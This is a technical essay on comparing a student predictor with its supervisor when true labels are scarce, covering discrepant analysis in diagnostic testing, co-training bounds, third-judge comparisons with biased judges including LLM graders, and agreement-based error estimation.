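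Some researchers now investigate disagreements between tests without revising their performance estimates. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports the results of further tests on the disputed samples, but calculates the panel's performance from the original comparison. Subtil and colleagues are less dismissive of discrepant analysis, which sometimes came closest to the true sensitivity and specificity in their theoretical comparison of several methods. However, their model assumes that the resolving test's errors are conditionally independent of the other two tests' errors.

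If the resolver is right, rechecking only the conflicts is enough to tell which test is more accurate overall. In the example, the new test is right on eight of the nine disagreements, so its accuracy is 7/220, or 3.2 percentage points, higher than the reference's. The rechecks also show that it finds four more ill people than the reference and raises three fewer false alarms.

The FDA accepts that rechecking only the people on whom the tests disagree shows which test is right more often, but says it can't show by how much. That is too strict for overall accuracy among the people tested, where the difference is exactly 7 in 220. It is correct for sensitivity and specificity, because we don't know how many of the 220 people are ill, and for the ratio of the two error rates. The new test makes 8 errors and the reference 15, but with the same disagreements, the counts would have been 1 and 8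 if all their shared answers had been right. To estimate sensitivity and specificity, the FDA recommends also rechecking a random sample of the people on whom the tests agree.

The alternative is to assume the older test's performance is known. Musgrove and colleagues did this for software that checks recordings from implanted heart monitors for an irregular rhythm. An updated version disagreed with the old one on 307 of 4,302 recordings, and experts judged only those. Musgrove and colleagues took the old version's specificity to be 72.7%, as an earlier study had found, and estimated the new version's at 87.5%. But when experts judged every recording from a later group of patients, the old version's specificity was 81.4%. If it had also been 81.4% in the first group, the same 307 judgements would have implied about 96% for the new version. The estimated gain of about 15 points would not have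 changed, because it depends only on the disagreements and on how many recordings were truly normal.

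## Bounds from two independent views of the same case

Machine-learning researchers have studied pairs of predictors that use different parts of a case and make independent errors once the true label is fixed. Two medical tests that use the same swab may not meet this condition, because they can fail together. When the condition holds, the predictors' rate of agreement limits how often each can be wrong, but it doesn't show which is wrong more often.

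### Co-training

*Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) proposed a way to learn from a few labelled cases and many unlabelled ones. One of its examples is recognising the home pages of university faculty. We can describe a page by the words on it or by the words in links to it, and the paper calls these two descriptions views. From a few labelled pages, one classifier might learn that the phrase "research interests" suggests a faculty page, and another might learn that a link reading "my advisor" suggests one. Each classifier then labels the unlabelled pages it is most confident about, and both train again with those labels added.

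Blum and Mitchell tested co-training on the task of finding course home pages among 1,051 pages from four computer science departments. They started with 12 labelled pages and used true labels to score the results. The error rate of the page-based classifier fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, while that of the link-based classifier fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%.

Their theory assumes sufficiency and conditional independence. Sufficiency means that either view alone is enough to determine the label. Conditional independence here means that once we know a page belongs to a faculty member, the words on it tell us nothing more about the links to it.

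Under these assumptions, a student can learn from its supervisor's labels without learning its mistakes. Suppose the supervisor reads only the page and mislabels 30% of each class, while the student reads only the links. The supervisor may always fail on faculty pages with unusual wording, but those pages have the same mix of links as other faculty pages. The mistakes therefore look like random noise to the student, and for any given links, 70% of the labels are correct. With enough cases, the student can learn the right answer for every link. Blum and Mitchell prove a general version of this for any task that an algorithm can learn from randomly mislabelled data.

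So training on the supervisor's labels doesn't by itself make the student's errors depend on the supervisor's, but it can if the student reads the same material as the supervisor. A student that sees the unusual wording can learn that such pages get the label "no", and will then repeat the mistake.

### What agreement implies

Suppose one person sees only the page and another sees only its links, and the two views are conditionally independent given the true label. If they agree much more often than chance, that agreement must come from the label. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester based a theorem on this idea in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (2001). They start from the data-processing inequality in information theory, which implies that one predictor's answer can't carry more information about the other's answer than about the true label.

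High agreement alone isn't enough, because two predictors that always answer yes agree on everything. The theorem therefore uses a margin for each possible answer i:

γ_i = P(S = i | W = i) − P(S ≠ i | W = i)

This is positive if the student agrees with more than half of the supervisor's i-answers. If it is positive for every answer, then, with unlimited data,

P(S ≠ i | Y = i) ≤ P(S ≠ i | W = i) / γ_i

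The left side is the student's error rate on cases whose true label is i, and we can observe everything on the right. Swapping S and W gives bounds on the supervisor's errors. The original theorem also allows predictors to abstain. For finite samples, it adds an allowance to the numerator and subtracts twice that allowance from the margin.

In the earlier example with D = 0.2, the student agrees with 80% of the supervisor's yes answers and 80% of its no answers. Both margins are 0.6, so the student is wrong on at most a third (0.2/0.6) of each class.

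The proof has five steps:

1. Because the two answers are conditionally independent, P(S = i | W = i) is a weighted average of the rates at which the student answers i in each true class. The weights are the shares of the supervisor's i-answers that belong to each class.
2. A positive margin means that this average is above one half. There must then be at least one class in which the student answers i more than half the time.
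3. This holds for every answer, and the student can't give two different answers more than half the time in the same class. Each answer therefore has its own class, which we can name after it.
4. In every other class, the student answers i less than half the time, so those classes lower the margin. Class i can contribute at most its weight. At least a share γ_i of the supervisor's i-answers must therefore be correct.
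5. On those correct answers, the student errs at its usual rate for class i. The student's disagreement with the supervisor's i-answers is therefore at least γ_i times that error rate, and dividing by γ_i gives the bound.

The same argument gives a tighter bound. By step 4, the largest rate in the weighted average is the one for class i, and an average can't exceed its largest term. So the student's error rate in class i is at most P(S ≠ i | W = i), without the division. In the example, this lowers the limit from a third to 0.2. Applied to medical tests, this bound is the earlier result that conditionally independent errors can make a new test's apparent sensitivity too low but never too high.

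Step 3 names the classes after the student's answers, so the theorem holds only up to a renaming and can't exclude the mirror world, where every true label is reversed. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest using a few labelled cases to match the names to the classes. For yes/no questions, we can instead assume that the supervisor is better than chance.

### Two small error rates and no ranking

Suppose the errors are conditionally independent and each predictor errs equally often on truly-yes and truly-no cases. The joint error rate is then e_S·e_W, so D = e_S + e_W − 2e_S·e_W, which we can rewrite as

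(1 − 2e_S)(1 − 2e_W) = 1 − 2D

With D = 0.2, the product is 0.6. If both predictors are better than chance, each factor is at most 1, so neither can be below 0.6. Each error rate is therefore at most 0.2. These pairs all satisfy the equation:

| Student's error rate, e_S | Supervisor's error rate, e_W | More accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | Student |
| 0.050 | 0.167 | Student |
| 0.113 | 0.113 | Neither |
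| 0.167 | 0.050 | Supervisor |
| 0.200 | 0 | Supervisor |

The better predictor is wrong on at most 11.3% of cases and the worse one on at least 11.3%, but we don't learn which is which.

The same problem arises when errors aren't symmetric. If the supervisor is always correct, the true label determines its answer, so the student's answer adds no information about it and conditional independence holds automatically. The same is true if the student is always correct. For yes/no questions, every agreement table therefore fits one world in which the student is perfect and the supervisor is wrong on D of the cases, and another in which the reverse is true. If the theorem's margins are positive in both directions, both predictors are also right on more than half of each class in both worlds, so assuming that they beat chance rules out neither world. The theorem therefore can't rank the predictors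 whenever it limits both their errors.

If we also assume that each predictor's error rate is the same in both classes, we can rank the student and supervisor, provided that the classes differ in size. Such errors pull a predictor's share of yes answers towards one half. Suppose the student answers yes on 66% of cases and the supervisor on 62%, and they disagree on 26%. The student's share is 16 points from one half and the supervisor's is 12, so 1 − 2e_S must be 4/3 of 1 − 2e_W. The disagreement rate makes the product of these two quantities 1 − 2 × 0.26 = 0.48, so the error rates are 0.1 for the student and 0.2 for the supervisor. This ranking depends heavily on the added assumption. Without it, the same three percentages are also consistent with a perfect supervisor and a student that is wrong on 18% of the truly-yes cases and 39% of the truly-no cases.

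We can learn more from the views themselves than from the answers. Blum and Mitchell draw a point for every page text and every link text, and a line between two points if some page combines them. Under sufficiency, a line never joins a text that means yes to one that means no. Under conditional independence, all the yes points are connected to each other, and so are all the no points. Unlimited unlabelled data would then show two separate groups, and once we knew which group was which, we could score both the student and the supervisor. However, a single faculty page with a misleading link could join the groups. Sufficiency also requires that half the material always determines the answer, which is a lot to assume if we doubt that even the supervisor can judge a task from all of it.

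Another predictor with independent errors would also help, since *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) shows that three such predictors are enough to estimate each one's accuracy on yes/no questions from their answers alone.

### Using a known error rate to refute independence

The agreement table alone can never refute conditional independence, because the worlds with a perfect predictor always satisfy it. It can do so if we also know the supervisor's error rate. Take a class in which the supervisor errs at rate w and the student at rate s. If their errors are independent there, they disagree on

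w(1 − s) + s(1 − w) = w + s(1 − 2w)

of the cases. This is at least w, provided that the supervisor is right at least half the time in that class. If that is true of both classes, D must be at least e_W.

Worlds A, B and C fail this test because D is 0.2 and e_W is 0.3. If we assume conditional independence anyway, we get 1 − 2e_S = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which implies an impossible student error rate of −25%.

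Somebody who didn't know the supervisor's error rate would have no such warning. If they saw 80% agreement and assumed independent views, they would conclude that neither predictor is wrong on more than 20% of cases. But the supervisor is wrong on 30% in all three worlds, and the student in world B is wrong on 50%, which exceeds even the looser limit of one third.

The mistake is worst when the student copies its supervisor perfectly. D is then zero, so the bound implies that both predictors are perfect, however often the supervisor is wrong. Training a student to fit its supervisor's labels more closely lowers D, and with it the bound on error, whether or not the student has become more accurate.

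Passing the test doesn't show that the errors are independent. Suppose that half the cases in each class are easy, and neither predictor gets them wrong. The other half are hard, and each predictor gets 40% of them wrong, independently of the other. Both have an overall error rate of 0.2, they are wrong together on 0.08 of all cases, and D is 0.24. This is above the supervisor's error rate, so the predictors pass the test. If we then assumed conditional independence, we would calculate the student's error rate as (0.24 − 0.2)/0.6, or about 7%, and conclude that it makes a third as many mistakes as its supervisor, even though the two are equally accurate. Giving the predictors different views wouldn't prevent this if some cases are hard in both views, such as a course page with odd wording and uninformative links.

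The upper limits on the error rates are less fragile than this estimate. For yes/no questions, the student's error rate is at most D exactly when the student repeats no more than half of the supervisor's errors, which is essentially Xu and colleagues' condition. The supervisor's error rate is at most D exactly when no more than half of the student's errors are shared. Both conditions hold in the example with easy and hard cases, so the limit of 0.24 is correct for both predictors. In world A, the student repeats only a third of the supervisor's errors, but all of its own errors are shared, so D is a valid limit for the student but not for the supervisor.

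### Weak dependence and expansion

Abney's *Bootstrapping* (2002) replaced conditional independence with a condition called weak dependence. *Co-Training and Expansion* (Balcan, Blum and Yang, 2004) stated a version of it for the cases whose true label is yes. For any set of page texts and any set of link texts, independence means that links from the second set are as common among yes pages with texts from the first set as among yes pages generally. Weak dependence requires only that they are at least α times as common, for some fixed α above zero.

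This is enough to extend what a student learns from a few cases to many others. Suppose a supervisor reads pages and identifies a small group of yes pages confidently and correctly. A student that reads links learns to recognise 99% of that group and misses 1%. If α is 0.5, the student misses at most 2% of all yes pages. If α is 0.1, it could miss up to 10%. To use this bound we need to know α, which depends on the true labels.

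Balcan and colleagues weaken the requirement further. They consider two learners that either say yes or have no opinion, and assume that a yes is never wrong. Among the truly-yes cases, let B be the share on which both say yes, N the share on which neither does and X the share on which exactly one does. The cases are ε-expanding if, for every pair of sets on which the learners might say yes,

X ≥ ε × min(B, N)

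In co-training, X covers the cases where one learner can teach the other. If ε is 0.2 and X is 0.01, then either B or N is at most 0.05. So if both learners correctly label more than 5% of the truly-yes cases, at most 5% are missed by both. Without expansion, the learners could agree on one familiar group of pages and never learn to recognize the rest.

Expansion can hold where weak dependence fails. In one of Balcan and colleagues' examples, each view has many clusters, and each cluster in the first view occurs with only three clusters in the second. Weak dependence fails because most pairs of clusters never occur together. But labels can still spread over several rounds, from a cluster in one view to its three partners in the other, then to their partners. Balcan and colleagues prove that co-training reaches any desired accuracy this way, and that it needs fewer rounds if ε is larger.

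The guarantee assumes that neither learner ever says yes wrongly, which is already enough to rank them. Whenever only one says yes, that one is right. So if we count "no opinion" as no, the learner that says yes more often is more accurate, with or without expansion. This doesn't help when the supervisor sometimes says yes wrongly. When Balcan and colleagues drop the assumption in a rough analysis, wrong yes labels spread along with the right ones. At first the learners find the true yes cases quickly, but once they have found most of them, further rounds mainly add mistakes. Later researchers have adapted expansion to students trained on weak labels.

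Assuming only weak dependence isn't enough to rank the student and supervisor either. Every world that satisfies conditional independence also satisfies weak dependence, so the two worlds with a perfect predictor remain possible.

### Whether real views are independent

Blum and Mitchell thought independence was a somewhat plausible starting point for web pages, since the person who writes a page is usually not the one who links to it. But their theorem implies that unlabelled data can turn a barely useful predictor into an almost perfect one, and they suggest this may be a reason to doubt the assumption. Dasgupta and colleagues say independence is at best approximately true.

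In *When Does Co-Training Work in Real Data?*, Du, Ling and Zhou (2010) measured how far real views depart from independence within each class. They tried to predict every feature of one view from the other view, and compared their accuracy with always guessing the feature's most common value. If the views were independent, the predictions should be no better than those guesses. On the course pages that Blum and Mitchell had used, some predictions were up to about 15 percentage points more accurate. Du and colleagues consider this small, and it may well be small enough for co-training to help. Comparing a student with its supervisor needs more precision, because even a small error covariance can shift the student's calculated error rate by several points. We can't convert the 15 points directly into a covariance.

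Many datasets don't come with two views. Du and colleagues took 30 of these and randomly split each one's features into two artificial views, 20 times per dataset. Co-training gave a significant improvement in 137 of the 600 attempts. They then used the true labels of each whole dataset to search for splits that came closer to sufficiency and independence. With these splits, co-training helped on 13 of the 30 datasets and hurt on one. When the search could use only the small labelled training sets, co-training helped on 8 and hurt on 5. Du and colleagues conclude that a small labelled set can't reliably show whether the sufficiency and independence assumptions hold, although co-training is meant for cases where only a small labelled set is available.

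Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, also write that suitable pairs of views are hard to find in practice. One of their examples is speech recognition, where one classifier could use the sound and another the speaker's lip movements. Even there, someone who mumbles may be hard both to hear and to lip-read.

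## A third judge that decides between student and supervisor

Even if the student's and supervisor's errors are conditionally independent, any agreement table that fits a perfect student also fits a perfect supervisor. Deciding between them requires more evidence, but not necessarily an answer key. A third judge, V, can be enough even if V is often wrong, no matter how the student's and supervisor's errors are related.

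### What the judge's agreement measures

Suppose V answers the same yes/no questions. Where the student and supervisor agree, V agrees with both or with neither, so these cases add equally to V's agreement with each. Where they disagree, V must agree with exactly one of them. From here on, let r be the share of disagreements on which V sides with the student. Then

V's agreement with the student − V's agreement with the supervisor = rD − (1 − r)D = D(2r − 1)

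This is the formula for relative accuracy, D(2q − 1), with V's answers in place of the true labels, and we can observe all of it. It doesn't tell us who is better without an assumption that connects r to q, because V's answers are one more part of the record.

The simplest is equal reliability: on the disagreements, V is right with the same probability v whether the student or the supervisor is the one that is right. V sides with the student by being right where the student is right, or by being wrong where the supervisor is right, so

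r = qv + (1 − q)(1 − v)

and rearranging gives

2r − 1 = (2q − 1)(2v − 1)

If v is above one half, r is above one half exactly when q is, so whichever of the two V sides with more often is more accurate. This doesn't require knowing the exact value of v. If we do know it, dividing D(2r − 1) by 2v − 1 gives the relative accuracy.

In the earlier table of 1,000 cases, the student is right on 120 of the 200 disagreements. A judge V with v = 0.8 sides with the student on 96 of those 120 and on 16 of the other 80, a total of 112, so r is 0.56. V agrees with the student 2.4 percentage points more often than with the supervisor. Dividing by 2v − 1, which is 0.6, gives the student's true lead of 4 points. If we knew only that v was above one half, we could still conclude that the lead was at least 2.4 points, because 2v − 1 is never more than 1.

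V can be less accurate than both the student and the supervisor. It can also share their mistakes on cases where they are both wrong, since those cases cancel. Platanios and colleagues need a much stronger assumption to calculate every predictor's error rate exactly, which is that at least three predictors err independently of one another.

### Earlier versions of the comparison

The derivation is short, and researchers in several fields have used some form of it. The closest version is the "adjudicated differential comparison" that Cormack and Kołcz (2009) applied to email in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*. They state that if a third set of labels is independent and right more often than not, whichever of two other sets agrees with it more often is closer to the truth. They test the difference with a sign test and don't estimate error rates.

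Cormack and Kołcz's data include 80,476 messages that web volunteers had each labelled at least twice and that the organisers of a spam-filtering competition had labelled carefully. They used one volunteer label per message as the ordinary label and another as the judge. The ordinary labels and the organisers' labels differed on 5,535 messages, and the judge matched the organisers on 4,068 of them. Cormack and Kołcz concluded that the organisers' labels were more accurate. If equal reliability holds, the identity implies that the difference was at least 3.2 percentage points. The judge may well have been biased towards the other volunteers' labels, but that would only have made the organisers' lead look smaller.

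Cormack and Kołcz also compared the organisers' labels with a spam filter that had learned from the ordinary volunteer labels. The judge sided with the filter significantly more often, so the student appears to have outperformed both its supervisor and the organisers' better labels. This result is less secure than the first because the judge was another volunteer. If the filter had learned the volunteers' common mistakes, the judge would mark those mistakes as correct. Cormack and Kołcz define the true label as the majority opinion of such volunteers, so a mistake that most volunteers make counts as the truth.

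*When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?* (Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks, 2008) proposes settling disagreements between an old and a new medical test with a "fair umpire". The umpire need not be perfect, but it must distinguish ill people from healthy ones and not favour either test. These are roughly the two conditions above, v greater than one half and equal reliability. The idea has not become routine. *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests* (White, Langendam and colleagues) reports that only 13 of 5,396 screened studies described how to establish a new reference standard.

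The factor 2v − 1 also appears in research on noisy labels. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, give a formula which implies that, if a random share η of yes/no labels is wrong, the measured difference in accuracy between two classifiers is 1 − 2η times the true one. They also prove that this kind of uniform noise is the only kind under which the most accurate classifier scores highest in every possible set of classifiers. To compare a single student with its supervisor, we only need V to be equally reliable on average over the two groups of disagreements. In one of their experiments with uneven noise, choosing the depth of a decision tree by its accuracy on noisy labels lowered true accuracy by 18 percentage points. Yet noisy labels worked nearly as well as clean ones for deciding when to stop training neural networks, which their theory doesn't explain.

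### When the judge leans

Now let V be right with probability v_S when the student is right and v_W when the supervisor is. Suppose the student is right on 70% of the disagreements, v_S is 0.5 and v_W is 0.9. Then

r = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38

The third judge, V, sides with the supervisor on 62% of the disagreements, so the better student looks worse. This happens even though V is better than chance overall, since it is also right on 62% of the disagreements.

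A judge can lean like this without favouring anybody. Suppose V reviews programs, flags half of the flawed ones and passes 90% of the sound ones. If every disagreement is over a program that the student flagged and the supervisor passed, the student is right exactly when the program is flawed. V then sides with the student in half of the cases where the student is right (v_S = 0.5) and with the supervisor in 90% of the cases where the supervisor is right (v_W = 0.9), even if V's errors are conditionally independent of everyone else's. We can avoid the problem by analysing programs that only the student flagged separately from those that only the supervisor flagged, using V's rates for flawed and sound programs.

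In general,

r = q·v_S + (1 − q)(1 − v_W)

Setting q to one half gives the value of r at which the two are equally accurate:

r* = (1 + v_S − v_W) / 2

As long as v_S + v_W is above 1, the student is ahead exactly when r is above r*. In the example r* is 0.3, so an r of 0.38 correctly favours the student. Solving for q gives

q = (r + v_W − 1) / (v_S + v_W − 1)

or 0.28/0.4 = 0.7 in the example. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, the same algebra that gave the share of ill people from an imperfect reference test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models.

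We rarely know v_S and v_W exactly, but we can use the threshold to check how sensitive the result is to them. If V favours the student, the student is ahead unless v_S exceeds v_W by 2r − 1 or more. With r = 0.56, the student is therefore not ahead if V leans towards it by 12 percentage points or more. The next table varies the lean, with r fixed at 0.56 and D at 0.2.

| v_S | v_W | Implied q | Relative accuracy |
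|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.68 | +0.073 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.040 |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.52 | +0.007 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.43 | −0.027 |

Leaning causes more error when the judge is weak. If we wrongly assume equal reliability, the estimated relative accuracy is off by D(v_S − v_W)/(v_S + v_W − 1), and the denominator goes to zero as the judge approaches chance. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, finds the same amplification for judges that mark each model's answers as right or wrong. In one comparison, a correction that assumed the same judge error rates for both models gave the wrong winner with high confidence. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and can let them differ between kinds of output.

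Measuring v_S and v_W directly requires true labels for some of the disagreements, and those labels already give an estimate of q. If we measure v_S and v_W on another task instead, we have to assume that the lean is the same on this one.

V's accuracy over all cases is a poor guide to its accuracy on the disagreements. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) consider a yes/no judge that is right only where all the classifiers it ranks are right. Whenever two of those classifiers disagree, one of them is wrong, so the judge is wrong as well. Equal reliability then holds exactly, but with v = 0, and the judge reverses the true ranking. They illustrate this with hypothetical improved versions of Claude Sonnet, made by correcting some of its wrong answers on a broad exam benchmark. GPT-4, whose own answers were right 84% of the time, ranked these models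 badly when used as the judge.

Suppose we know only V's overall error rate, e_V. All its errors might fall on disagreements and favour the same side. Each such error moves a case from one party's total to the other's, so D(2r − 1) can differ from the relative accuracy by up to 2e_V. Dorner and colleagues reach the same limit, and note that top models often differ by only a few percentage points. A judge would then have to be right more than 99% of the time to guarantee the correct order.

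### Who or what could be the judge

The supervisor's own labels can't serve as V, and a second model trained on them would probably favour the supervisor too. A model from the same family as the student might favour the student. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models used as answer keys overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. The underrating is a particular worry when we suspect that the student is more accurate than anything else available.

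Using several models reduces random errors, but not a bias they share. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), three models all disagreed with a human vote on 15.8% of comparisons between chatbot replies. If their disagreements had been independent, this would have happened on 3.5%. However, each vote came from a single user, and all three models would disagree with an unusual vote even if they shared no bias.

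A delayed real-world outcome, such as whether a program fails within a year, has the advantage of not coming from another reader of the same material. But some flaws never cause a visible failure, so judging by failures is biased towards whoever said "safe". An outcome can also depend on what people did in the meantime. If doctors treat everybody the old test marks as ill, some will recover because of the treatment, and their results will look like false alarms by the old test.

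Glasziou and colleagues include prognosis and response to treatment among their possible umpires. These are biased if the two tests find different kinds of cases. For example, a more sensitive scan might correctly detect small blood clots that would never have caused trouble. The patients would do well, which would make the older scan that missed the clots look right. *Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes* advises reviewers to consider whether the people a new test identifies have a different range of disease, and whether prognosis varies across that range.

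With a physical measurement, the main danger is a constant offset. A sensor that reads too high will say "above the limit" too often, and so favour whichever party says that more often in the disagreements. For numerical predictions scored by squared error, noise that averages to zero whatever the student and supervisor predict adds the same amount to both errors and cancels. An offset b, however, adds

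2b × (average of S − average of W)

to the student's apparent lead. If a thermometer reads 2 degrees too high and the student's predictions are on average 1 degree above the supervisor's, the student gains 4 squared degrees that it hasn't earned.

Economists have studied this problem because nobody can observe the true volatility of a share price, even afterwards. Patton (2007), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, shows that a noisy measure that is right on average preserves the ranking of two forecasts under squared error, but not under every score. If we compare square roots instead, with the squared daily return as the measure and normally distributed returns, the forecast with the best expected score is about 64% of the true variance, so an exact forecast would score worse on average. Nagata and Oya (2012), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison with Biased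 Proxy and Related Test Statistic*, consider the further problem that a common measure built from price changes within the day is probably biased as well as noisy.

The last candidate is a person with a tool, such as a programmer with a debugger. This person may confirm simple flaws but miss subtle ones, which would favour the supervisor wherever the student is right for reasons that are hard to follow. The bias could easily favour the student instead if the tool is an assistant built from the student, or if the person reads the student's explanation but not the supervisor's. Hiding who gave each answer removes one source of bias, but one side's correct answers may still be harder to check than the other's.

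A judge's bias matters less if it affects both the student and the supervisor. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* simulated two medical tests scored against the same imperfect reference, and found a strong bias in the difference between them only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. A student and its supervisor may be similar enough for an outside judge to treat them alike. A judge that probably favours the supervisor is a safer choice, because a win for the student would then be convincing.

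### Trusted labels on a sample of disagreements

If V is always right, v is 1 and r equals q. This is the case when experts correctly label a random sample of the disagreements. Equal reliability then holds automatically, and the only remaining uncertainty is sampling error.

The appropriate test is the exact one-sided McNemar test, which *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses to check whether a modified model has become less accurate. It asks how likely the student would be to win at least this many of the labelled disagreements if each were a coin toss. To tell q = 0.6 from q = 0.5 with an 80% chance of success, and a 5% chance of a false alarm, takes about 160 labelled disagreements. The usual approximation is

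n ≈ [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 153

and the exact test needs a few more. With D = 0.2, we would need about 800 cases to find 160 disagreements, but nobody has to label the other 640. The labelled cases must be a random sample. If experts skip the disagreements they find too hard, they learn q only for the easy ones.

An imperfect judge with equal reliability needs more verdicts, because the gap to detect shrinks to 2v − 1 times its size. The number rises to about 430 for v = 0.8 and about 3,900 for v = 0.6. This calculation for comparing two predictors is analogous to Lam and Stork's calculation of how many noisy labels are worth one perfect label. Verdicts from a model may be easy enough to collect that the larger number doesn't matter, but collecting more doesn't reduce a judge's lean toward the student or the supervisor.

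Dorner and colleagues describe a way to combine the judge's verdicts with trusted labels. The method takes the judge's verdicts on many cases, uses a small labelled sample to estimate their average error, and subtracts it. The resulting estimate is correct on average even if the judge is biased. How much this reduces the number of labels needed depends on the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. In the example with q = 0.6 and v = 0.8, V's verdicts on a very large number of disagreements would reduce the trusted labels needed by about 35%. For the related task of scoring a single model, Dorner and colleagues prove that no such method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model.

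## Estimating every error rate from three or more predictors

The third judge's comparison shows which of two predictors is more accurate, but not how accurate either is. If we assume all three make independent errors, their agreement rates determine every error rate exactly. When that assumption fails, the calculation can rank the best predictor last without any sign that the ranking is wrong.

### Three agreement rates and three error rates

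Platanios and colleagues derive the solution for yes/no questions. Let a_SW be the share of cases on which the student and supervisor agree, and define a_SV and a_WV in the same way for a third predictor, V. If errors are independent over all cases together, the earlier relation between D and the two error rates becomes

2a_SW − 1 = (1 − 2e_S)(1 − 2e_W)

and similarly for the other two pairs. Each factor on the right is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for a coin flip. We can multiply the two equations that involve the student and divide by the one that doesn't:

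(1 − 2e_S)² = (2a_SW − 1)(2a_SV − 1) / (2a_WV − 1)

Everything on the right is observable. The same steps give e_W and e_V.

Suppose the student is wrong on 10% of cases, the supervisor on 30% and V on 20%, with independent errors. The student then agrees with the supervisor on 66% of cases and with V on 74%, and the supervisor agrees with V on 62%. For the student, the formula gives 0.32 × 0.48 / 0.24 = 0.64. The square root is 0.8, so e_S is 0.1. The formula also recovers 0.3 for the supervisor and 0.2 for V. The negative square roots give the mirror world, with error rates of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, so we still have to assume that the predictors beat chance.

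### What shared errors do to the formula

Now suppose the student and supervisor are each wrong on 30% of cases, and wrong together on 20% of all cases. V is wrong on 20% of cases, independently of both. The student and supervisor then agree on 80% of cases, and V agrees with each of them on 62%.

| | True error rate | Formula's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Supervisor | 0.30 | 0.11 |
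| V | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The high agreement between student and supervisor lowers the formula's error estimates for both. V disagrees with them more often than they disagree with each other, so it gets the highest estimated error rate, although it is the most accurate of the three. All three estimates are between 0 and 0.5, so they look reasonable.

The comparison between student and supervisor is more robust than the estimates themselves. Dividing the student's equation by the supervisor's and taking the square root gives

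(1 − 2e_S) / (1 − 2e_W) = (2a_SV − 1) / (2a_WV − 1)

The agreement between student and supervisor cancels out, so errors that only those two share can't change which of them appears more accurate. This is the same comparison as the one using a third judge, and it still requires V's errors to be independent of the student's and the supervisor's.

If V shares errors with the supervisor, the formula can rank the student and supervisor in the wrong order. Suppose V is another model trained on the supervisor's labels. V and the supervisor are each wrong on 30% of cases and both wrong on 20%, while the student is wrong on 20%, independently of both. The three agreement rates have the same values as before but belong to different pairs, so the formula now estimates an error rate of 35% for the student and 11% for the supervisor. The student is 10 percentage points more accurate than the supervisor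 but appears to be 23 points less accurate.

Sometimes the formula gives an impossible error rate, which at least serves as a warning. In world A, the student corrects most of the supervisor's errors and makes no new ones. If V is independent and has an error rate of 20%, the formula gives the student an error rate of −5%.

### Why adding predictors doesn't close the gap

A larger panel does not automatically reveal the dependence or let us correct for it, as Platanios and colleagues show. With N predictors, every subset of two or more has an agreement rate, the share of cases on which all its members give the same answer. These rates give 2^N − N − 1 equations. The unknowns are the N individual error rates and the joint error rate of each of those subsets, or 2^N − 1 in total. There are therefore N more unknowns than equations, and each additional predictor widens the gap by one.

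The real gap is larger because some of the equations are redundant. With three predictors and two possible answers, either all three pairs agree on a case or exactly one pair does. The three-way agreement rate therefore follows from the pairwise rates:

a_SW + a_SV + a_WV = 1 + 2a_SWV

N predictors can split into two camps in 2^(N−1) ways, counting unanimity as one. The shares of these splits add up to 1, so at most 2^(N−1) − 1 equations can be independent.

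| Predictors | Equations | Equations that can carry separate information | Unknown error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 11 | 7 | 15 |
| 10 | 1,013 | 511 | 1,023 |

Corrada-Emmanuel objects that the equations in the original count aren't independent. This objection strengthens the conclusion. The earlier proof for any record O also applies, since even a thousand predictors' answers are only part of the record.

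If the predictors' errors are independent, each joint error rate is the product of the individual error rates. This leaves only the N individual error rates unknown, so three predictors already give three useful equations for three unknowns.

### Choosing the least dependent solution

Platanios and colleagues don't want to assume full independence, so they choose the solution that comes closest to it. Among all sets of error rates that fit the agreement rates, they pick the one that minimises

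the sum, over all subsets of two or more predictors, of (joint error rate − product of the individual error rates)²

They keep every individual error rate below 0.5 and require that a group's joint error rate never exceed that of a smaller group within it.

The researchers tested the method on NELL, a system that learns facts from web pages. For each of 15 categories, such as rivers or fruit, four classifiers judged whether a noun phrase belonged to the category. One used the phrase's spelling, and the others used the adjectives, verbs or longer phrases that appeared with it. Each category had about 20,000 labelled examples, which the researchers used only to check the estimates. The estimated error rates were off by an average of 0.5 percentage points, and the method ranked the four classifiers correctly in all 15 categories. The formula that assumes independence, applied to three of the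 classifiers, was off by 2.8 points and gave some impossible error rates.

A second test used brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter novel. Each classifier used a different feature of the text to decide which of two passages matched 40 seconds of brain activity. The estimated error rates were off by an average of 11 points with four classifiers and 4.4 with eight, so using more classifiers helped in practice.

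These results are good even though pairs of the NELL classifiers erred together, on average, several times as often as independent classifiers would. But the method succeeds only where the true solution is close to the least dependent one. In the example with shared errors, the incorrect rates of 0.11, 0.11 and 0.35 fit the data with no dependence. The sum is 0 for the incorrect solution and about 0.013 for the true one, so the method returns the incorrect solution however much data we have.

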